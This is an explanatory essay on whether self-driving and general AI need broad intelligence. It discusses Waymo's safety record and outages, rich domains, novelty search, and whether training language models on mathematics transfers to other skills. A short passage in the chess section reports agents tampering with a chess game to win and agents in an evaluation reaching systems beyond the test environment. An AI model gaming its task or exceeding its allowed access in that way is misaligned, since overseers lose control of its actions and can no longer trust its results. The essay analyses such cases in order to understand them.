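Waymo runs level 4 taxis in American cities. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), the cars rely on detailed maps that the company prepares in advance and compare them with what their cameras and laser sensors detect. Since the map already shows where the lanes run and where to expect a traffic light, the car has to find out what has changed since the map was made.

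Waymo also chooses its territory. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that in November 2026 the company had 13 operating areas and had allowed its cars onto freeways in five of them. Waymo expands its territory as it gains confidence. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, describes an expansion that took about a week in October. Waymo can also shrink its territory quickly. In May, it suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

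A self-driving car can send a question to a person when its software is uncertain what to do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer the cars' requests, and the software can reject their advice. They don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. According to a report from Senator Markey's office, all seven companies it questioned claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

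We can estimate from these figures how independent the cars are. They drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. At an average speed of 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars would have been moving at any moment. If each had needed help every two minutes, roughly what Brooks reported for San Francisco's driverless cars, each assistant would have had to answer about eleven requests a minute. Waymo's cars must therefore drive without help for much longer than two minutes at a time, though the company's figures don't show how long.

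### What the safety figures measure

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, though that reduction varied a good deal between types of crash.

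| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |

The figures include crashes regardless of fault, which may be why the last type fell least. A car can do less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

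Waymo compiles the comparison itself, though from crash reports that regulators require and other researchers can check. Data on human crashes are less complete because people don't report every collision to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its count of all injury crashes but not in its count of serious ones, and it concedes that no perfect comparison is available. A gap of 58 to three is too large for these details to explain. The domain limits the figures more. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who point out that the cars only travel on urban roads mapped in advance, and the human benchmark excludes freeways.

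The figures also measure only part of the goal. A taxi that stops in the middle of a junction and waits for help has injured nobody, but it hasn't delivered its passenger and it is blocking the traffic behind it.

### A blackout and a line of cones

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's engineers had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote assistant a request for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the intersection, so that other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service.

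To see how the backlog could form, suppose 70 assistants each take half a minute to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 130 questions arrive each minute, nobody waits long. If 150 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour it holds 600 questions, and a new one waits over four minutes. On a normal day, cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, so a small staff can cover a large fleet, but in a blackout many cars need help at once.

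It also makes stopping a much worse response. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but several can close a junction. Some of the taxis were blocking each other, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Freeing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Officials and Waymo agreed at a city hearing that the company relied too much on emergency crews to remove disabled cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

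Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, which should help in the next blackout. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Philip Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

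Freeway roadworks have been a harder problem to fix. Waymo opened its freeway service in November 2025, paused it in May 2026 because of trouble in construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and later resumed the service. Infobae reports that 11 more cars entered closed freeway lanes from the start of October, three of them three days after Waymo had changed its operating conditions to keep its cars away from closures. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States. It said that nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes and that its taxis were still making over half a million trips a week on ordinary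 streets.

Any driving instructor would list roadworks among the things to prepare for, along with school buses, which Waymo's cars have also passed illegally. But listing a kind of situation in advance evidently isn't enough if its instances vary too much. At roadworks, someone may have knocked a cone over, a barrier may stand at an odd angle, or a worker may be signalling by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of the company's November recalls followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. A person would probably assume that the officer was still there and still in charge.

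### Does driving take general AI?

Waymo's cars carry passengers through mapped city streets with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, using driving software that can't run a shop or write a letter. For that one job, this record refutes the claim some people have made that full self-driving needs something close to general AI because almost anything can happen on the road. Brooks's argument about blizzards and tumbleweed is a version of that claim. The record is partly due to the people who draw the maps, answer the cars' requests for help and suspend service in storms, but 70 assistants are too few to be driving 3,000 cars themselves.

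The record also weakens the intuition behind the claim. Human drivers are generally capable, yet they have about 20 times as many serious crashes per mile as Waymo. On an ordinary street, much of safe driving may consist of looking in every direction at once and never being tired, drunk or distracted. A machine can do all of this without general capability.

But the record doesn't refute the claim for level 5, which no company's taxi service has had to meet. A level 5 car would have to drive in bad weather and in places without a prepared map, perhaps with no phone signal to call for help. It would also have to handle what comes after stopping. The failures on freeways don't establish the claim either, since a better specialised program might fix them. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school-bus violations under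 review came after Waymo's first fix, but also that the company said it had received no citations since March 2026.

Whether a self-driving car needs general intelligence depends largely on how the trouble is distributed among kinds of rare event. Suppose there are a million kinds, each of which happens once in ten billion miles. A car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and fixing a thousand kinds would remove only 0.1% of the trouble, so the car would need some general way of making sense of new situations. If instead a hundred kinds caused nine-tenths of the trouble, fixing those hundred would make the car ten times more reliable, and its makers could keep improving it this way for years without anything resembling general intelligence. Floods, school buses and roadworks have each come up repeatedly, as we'd expect in the second case. But roadworks continued to cause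 trouble after two rounds of correction, which suggests that some "kinds" are really many different situations with one name.

### Chess in a room

Cars leave their domain when the world around them changes, but a system can also leave the world its designers had in mind by acting on things they didn't consider. Yudkowsky contrasts chess as a set of rules with a chess game between two people in a room. Under the rules, a player can only choose a legal move. In the room, the player could also annoy the opponent, offer a bribe, move a piece while nobody is looking, or pay the referee. The goal and the rule book are the same, but there are far more ways to win.

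Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its possible strategies must be too numerous and irregular for us to find all the best ones by searching, and our knowledge of how it works must not let us rule out any event or goal with certainty. Chess as a set of rules partly meets the first condition, since no person can search it fully. It fails the second because we can be sure, for example, that a player with only a king left will never give checkmate, however brilliant the player. In a real game, though, that player might still talk the opponent into resigning. Yudkowsky ranks even real-world noughts and crosses as richer than Go played purely by its rules.

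He proposes that almost all real-world domains are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others. He makes "almost all" and "might" usable by restating the claim in terms of superintelligent machines. He says we should assign at least a one-in-three chance that such a machine has strategies we couldn't anticipate, unless it has hardly any options, such as when it can only report whether mathematical statements have proofs.

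This is a reasonable rule of caution, though the one in three is a judgement, not a calculated figure. It is less useful for working out what a task requires, because many of the extra means in a rich domain matter only to a system that can find and use them. The table compares three players with the same goal.

| Player | What it can observe | What it can do | Means of winning besides good moves |
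|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess engine | The position | Choose a legal move | None it could find |
| Person at a tournament | The board, the opponent, the referee | Move pieces, speak, touch things | Distraction, bribery, cheating |
| Language-model agent with access to the computer running the game | Text and files | Send moves, run commands | Changing the program or its record of the game |

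A chess engine in the same hall as the person would gain nothing from the nervous opponents and corruptible referees, just as Deep Blue could do nothing about its off switch.

A player doesn't have to be clever just because the domain is rich. A child can learn a few rules for noughts and crosses that guarantee at least a draw, and the rules still work in a real room as long as the opponent doesn't cheat. A player who had to win every game, even against someone who never made a mistake, would need to do something other than make moves on the board. Actions outside the listed moves therefore become necessary when ordinary play can't achieve the goal, or when a rival has started using them. A taxi only has to reach its destination, which requires almost none of the strange things that somebody could do with a car.

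A system does not have to be very intelligent to find a means that its designers overlooked. An evolutionary algorithm, which changes designs at random and keeps those that score best, was once used to design a circuit that would produce a regular pulse. It produced a set of transistors that worked as a radio and picked up a pulse from outside. Nothing in the algorithm described a radio. Many attempts, a score and real electronic parts that responded to signals in the room were enough to produce one.

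More capable systems have done similar things with software. In 2025, researchers told language-model agents to win at chess, and some interfered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation reached computer systems outside the one meant for the test.

In both cases, the designers' description of the task covered less than the agents could affect. A system's environment includes everything its actions can change, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If an agent can run commands on the computer that stores a chess game, the stored game is part of its environment, even if its instructions mention only moves. Telling the agent to make legal moves changes the instructions but doesn't narrow the environment. To do that, someone has to remove the agent's access to the stored game, for example by running the game on a separate machine that accepts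 only legal moves.

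## Does training on one goal produce the abilities that the goal calls for?

A goal can require an ability that training on the goal never produces. Suppose a household robot has to choose forty correct commands in a row to make a cup of tea, and its only reward is for the finished tea. If it chooses among ten commands at random, it will succeed about once in $10^{40}$ attempts. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the robot's parameters $\theta$ according to

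$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; R\,\nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(\text{actions taken})$$

Here $R$ is the reward, and the rest of the expression is the direction that makes the actions just taken more likely. When $R$ is zero, the attempt changes nothing, whether it went wrong at the first command or the last.

Designers can reward steps along the way, as in the Minecraft diamond task, or score how close each attempt came to success. But a score for closeness can steer a learner away from the solution. A Chinese finger trap is a woven tube that holds a finger in each end and tightens when the fingers pull apart. Pushing the fingers further in loosens it. A learner that earned points for moving its fingers apart would keep pulling and stay trapped.

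### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested how much a misleading score matters. They simulated a robot in a maze, steered by a small neural network. The robot could sense its distance from the walls in six directions and the approximate direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 250 networks, copied the ones with the highest scores and randomly changed the copies.

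Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with different scores. One score measured how close the robot was to the goal at the end of its run. Another measured novelty, meaning how far the robot finished from the places where other robots had finished:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the robot's final position, and $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$ are the nearest final positions of other robots, including some from earlier in the search. The distances are squared, so with $k=3$, a robot that finished 1, 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours would score 2, while one that finished 10, 10 and 20 units away would score 200. The goal doesn't appear in the formula. The researchers checked whether a robot had reached it only to know when to stop.

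As a control, they also gave the networks random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Runs per method | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 | Not tested |

The closeness and novelty searches both solved the medium maze in all 40 runs, but the novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the closeness search about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends that come near the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. In the closeness search, robots that drove into a dead end scored well and their descendants filled the population, while robots that set off along the real route scored too badly to leave descendants. In the novelty search, robots stopped earning points for ending in a dead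 end once enough others had finished there.

The maze, the robot and the algorithm were the same each time, so the failures came from the score. Reaching the goal required the ability to steer around walls, and the robots mostly acquired it when their score had nothing to do with the goal. Strictly, though, the unsuccessful robots trained on a stand-in for the goal, which was their straight-line distance to it. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) points out that this distance ignores walls. Distance along the corridors would have been a much better guide, but the researchers would have had to solve the maze to calculate it.

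Lehman and Stanley found a smaller difference with a simulated two-legged robot. Over 50 runs with each method, robots from the search for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots scored on distance. A robot that starts moving its legs rhythmically usually falls over at first, so scoring on distance can eliminate it before it learns to balance.

### The argument against ambitious objectives

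In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) generalise from such results and propose that "most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves". The steps towards a distant goal often look nothing like the goal, so a learner that keeps only what resembles success will discard them. Their later book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, gives the example of rock and roll, which came out of jazz and blues even though early jazz musicians weren't trying to invent it.

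The search for novelty succeeded in only five runs out of 100, however, when the maze was missing two walls. Robots could drive off into empty space, so they could always finish somewhere new without learning anything about mazes. Novelty had worked in the closed maze because there were few new places to finish. An open-ended environment offers endless ways to do something new, most of them useless, so the method depended on a narrow environment more than its success suggests.

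Someone also has to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley compared the robots' final positions, which was sensible for a task about reaching a place. The method still worked when they recorded the robot's position 200 times per run or divided the maze into a coarse grid, so the choice didn't have to be exact. But when they described each robot only by its closeness to the goal and rewarded unusual values, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. In the later tests in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, novelty search also succeeded less often on harder mazes, with 49 successes on the medium maze and 24 on the hardest.

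Another weakness of the rock and roll story is that it starts from a success. Most musical experiments led nowhere, and we rarely hear about them. Ambitious objectives have also worked well in some settings. AlphaZero trained only on the results of games, and it won often enough to learn from winning because its opponent was always about as good as it was. The argument against objectives is therefore most convincing when a goal is far away and nobody can arrange a series of easier successes. Lehman and Stanley themselves suggest rewarding novelty and progress together, since a search for novelty alone does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one.

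### Predicting the next word

Language models begin their training with a goal that avoids the problem of rare rewards. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to each possible next word. (Strictly, it predicts words and fragments of words from a fixed list.) If it gave the actual next word a probability of $p$, its error is

$$-\ln p$$

Training adjusts the model to reduce its average error. The formula for that error fits on one line, and the set of possible outputs is small compared with everything an agent might do in an office. But every word in the training text provides feedback, and even a poor guess indicates how to adjust the model.

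Lowering the error takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. Knowing geography helps to predict the next word after "the capital of Greenland is", and being able to add helps to predict the end of a sum. Predicting a line of dialogue may depend on knowing what one character is hiding from another. Suppose a model gives "Nuuk" a probability of 1% and later learns to give it 50%. Its error on that word falls from 4.6 to 0.7. If the fact matters once in ten million words, the average error falls by only 0.0000004, but over a trillion words the fact comes up 100,000 times, so training has many chances to reinforce it. The same is true of very many other facts and skills, provided the network has enough capacity to learn them.

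Training on a simple goal can produce this broad knowledge when the text is broad and the score depends on its content. If we trained the same network with the same score on records of chess games alone, it might learn a good deal about openings, and perhaps about the habits of players, but nothing about places such as Greenland. A model that only had to predict whether the next character was a space could do quite well by learning spelling and a little grammar, however varied its training text.

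David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the four people who proposed that reward is enough, accept much of this history. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they write that earlier reinforcement learners did not cross the gap from closed simulations to open-ended reality, while training on human text produced a much wider range of competence. They object that training on human text also ties a model to what people already believe. A model trained on texts from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and that answer would score well because the model is rewarded for predicting what people would write, including their mistakes.

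When a model is trained to predict text, its guesses also never change the text that comes next, so it can learn how people describe running a shop without ever dealing with the results of its own orders. Training on text shows that training on one simple score can produce broad knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that the same training produces an agent that uses this knowledge well over a long period.

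### Thousands of generated games

DeepMind tried to train agents with broad abilities, without using human text, by generating a huge variety of games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, an environment in which players move around three-dimensional landscapes with ramps, walls and movable objects. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player, and the behaviour of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple ball while standing near a yellow one, or to keep out of an opponent's sight. During each two-minute game, the agent sees its goal and earns one point for every moment the goal is satisfied.

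A few elements can be combined into many goals. The objects come in three colours and four shapes, so there are twelve kinds, and 66 ways to ask for one kind to be near another. Requiring two of these conditions at once gives 2,145 goals, not counting those that involve players, floors or holding things.

The agent trained on about 700,000 games. Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent, so they had to keep changing the mixture in response to what the agent could do. An agent learns little from a game in which it never scores or always scores. The researchers also trained agents in successive generations, each starting from what the previous one had learned.

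The final agent earned some reward in every test game that people could solve, including hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never played. When it had not learned how to reach a goal, it often moved objects around until it detected that the goal was met. Another half-hour of training on a new task often made it much better at that task, while an agent trained from scratch often failed to learn the task at all.

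Earning some reward is a much lower standard than playing well. The controls, physics and kinds of object also stayed the same, so the agent never faced a new kind of world. XLand does show that training across many goals and layouts can produce skills that carry over to unfamiliar ones. It doesn't support the claim that one goal is enough, unless we describe the agent's goal as following its current instruction, which is a simple goal only because the designers put the variety into the instructions.

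### Does practice at mathematics improve other skills?

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can train a model on one subject and measure how its abilities in others change. Mathematics is a popular choice because a program can check the answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes those with the correct answer more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models that others had trained to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved correspondingly at other tasks. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and other copies to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems. The table gives scores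 in per cent and, of the copies trained by imitation, includes only the one that scored higher at mathematics.

| Test | Subject | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
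| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation made the model worse at programming, medicine and following instructions. Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's existing knowledge less than imitation does, because it reinforces solutions the model wrote itself.

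The size of the transfer is harder to judge. The average score on the four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine rises from about 30 to 51. (The paper prints 60 for the second average, which doesn't match its four scores.) About two thirds of that rise comes from planning, where imitation helped just as much. The planning score jumped from 11% to over 65% after practice at a different subject, which may partly mean that the original model was bad at giving its answers in the expected form. On the other three tests, the average gain was between nine and ten points, and medicine improved by less than three.

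Other experiments found less transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improved performance on unseen mathematics problems, both easy and hard, but brought only marginal gains in programming and science. Larger models got worse at logic puzzles that involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found some transfer between mathematics and code, but little from either to less structured subjects.

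*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, that reasoning patterns transfer effectively. It reports that two smaller models, with about three and four billion parameters, kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming after training on mathematics. But a slight improvement in one paper may be much the same result as a marginal gain in another. Part of the disagreement is over whether to judge the result by how much ability the model kept or by how little it gained.

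The rest may depend on the models' original training text. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved even when the practice problems came from other domains, while performance in logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with practice in the same domain. The paper attributes the difference to the large amount of mathematics, code and science in the original training text. On this account, reinforcement learning in one subject helps a model use knowledge it already has in another, so it can't help much in subjects where the model has little knowledge. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, gives a similar explanation and adds that practice on harder tasks can damage performance on easier, related ones.

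If that explanation is right, even the favourable results don't show a narrow goal creating general ability. All these models were trained on a wide range of text before they were rewarded for correct answers. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct solution, so training would have nothing to reinforce, as with the robot making tea. Training on a mixture of all six domains improved reasoning across them with little interference between them, which again favours breadth.

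### What natural selection can tell us

People who expect a simple goal to produce general intelligence can cite evolution as an apparent example. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and after more than three billion years it had produced people, who write symphonies and build telescopes. Sceptics can answer that the same criterion produced tapeworms, which have no gut because they absorb food that their host has digested, and cave fish that have lost their eyes. Selection favours an ability only while having it leads to more descendants than lacking it, and for most species a specialised way of life has been enough.

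Some biologists doubt that selection was even the main reason why complex organisms appeared. Lehman and Stanley describe a controversial view on which complexity mostly spreads by chance. To see how this could happen, imagine that each lineage starts with a complexity of zero and moves up or down by one step at random in each period, except that it can't go below zero. The average after $n$ steps is about

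$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

which is 8 after 100 steps and 80 after 10,000. The average rises and a few lineages get very far, though most stay relatively near the bottom and nothing favours complexity at any step. If life works partly like this, the history of evolution is not a clean test of what one criterion can produce. Strong selection might even have slowed things down by removing every departure from what already worked, as it did with the robots in the hard maze.

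We also can't learn much about the odds from the fact that evolution produced us. Whether intelligent life arises on one inhabited planet in ten or one in a billion, everyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it arose. Treating human evolution as a typical training run is therefore like estimating the chance of winning a lottery by surveying only winners. Some philosophers would still favour the higher estimate because it predicts more observers, but philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason.

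Other animals provide evidence that is less affected by this problem, because we could have existed to ask the question even if they had not been clever. Octopuses can solve puzzles, though our last common ancestor with them lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Crows can make tools, and their line separated from ours long before apes existed. These abilities suggest that selection can produce flexible problem-solving more than once, at least from ancestors that already had nerves and muscles. But as far as we know, the step to language and cumulative technology happened in only one group of closely related species.

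Human evolution therefore shows that a process with a simple criterion can produce general capability in a rich enough world. It gives little indication of how often this happens, and evolution worked on vast numbers of organisms in parallel. An engineer with a single agent and a limited budget can't assume the same result. However, the engineer can choose the environment, and could design one in which specialists keep failing.

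### Learning without human text

Silver and Sutton want to recover what they think AI lost when it turned to human text. Their essay describes agents that learn continuously over months or years, act through computers or laboratory equipment, and receive rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant's reward might depend on its user's heart rate and sleep, for example, and a science agent's on the strength of a new material. They repeat the argument that even one such reward might produce broad ability. But they concede that an agent pursuing it wouldn't obviously do what its users wanted, so they propose combining different measurements for different users.

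Their main evidence from recent systems is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is strong evidence that learning from experience can go far in mathematics. But the checker's rules are exact and never change, and the human proofs helped AlphaProof get past the stage where every attempt fails.

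Silver left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. Fortune (2026) reports that Silver had said on a podcast that language models are powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and that going further requires AI systems that can "figure things out for themselves". Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses no pre-training and no human data. This would make its system a much purer test of the training claim than any language model.

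Ineffable Intelligence's announcements so far concern money, people and computers. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. In September it confirmed six senior hires, whom it calls cofounders, including Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on XLand and on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players at the video game StarCraft II. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing.

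None of these announcements includes an experimental result. Sequoia writes that Silver "is proving" that agents trained purely in an environment can develop strategies unlike those of people, but the breakthrough it describes is his earlier work on Go at DeepMind. Silver's earlier work showed that reinforcement learning can exceed human play in games with fixed rules. To support the larger claim, Silver's company would need an agent that began without human text and became competent at many kinds of task that its designers hadn't built into its training.

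The agent would also need somewhere to learn. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded a separate company, Oak Lab, argue that the world is massively more complex than any simulator. If so, an agent that learns only in simulations may miss much of what it needs to know. Learning in the real world would expose it to that complexity, but it would have far fewer attempts to learn from, because its failures could bankrupt real shops.
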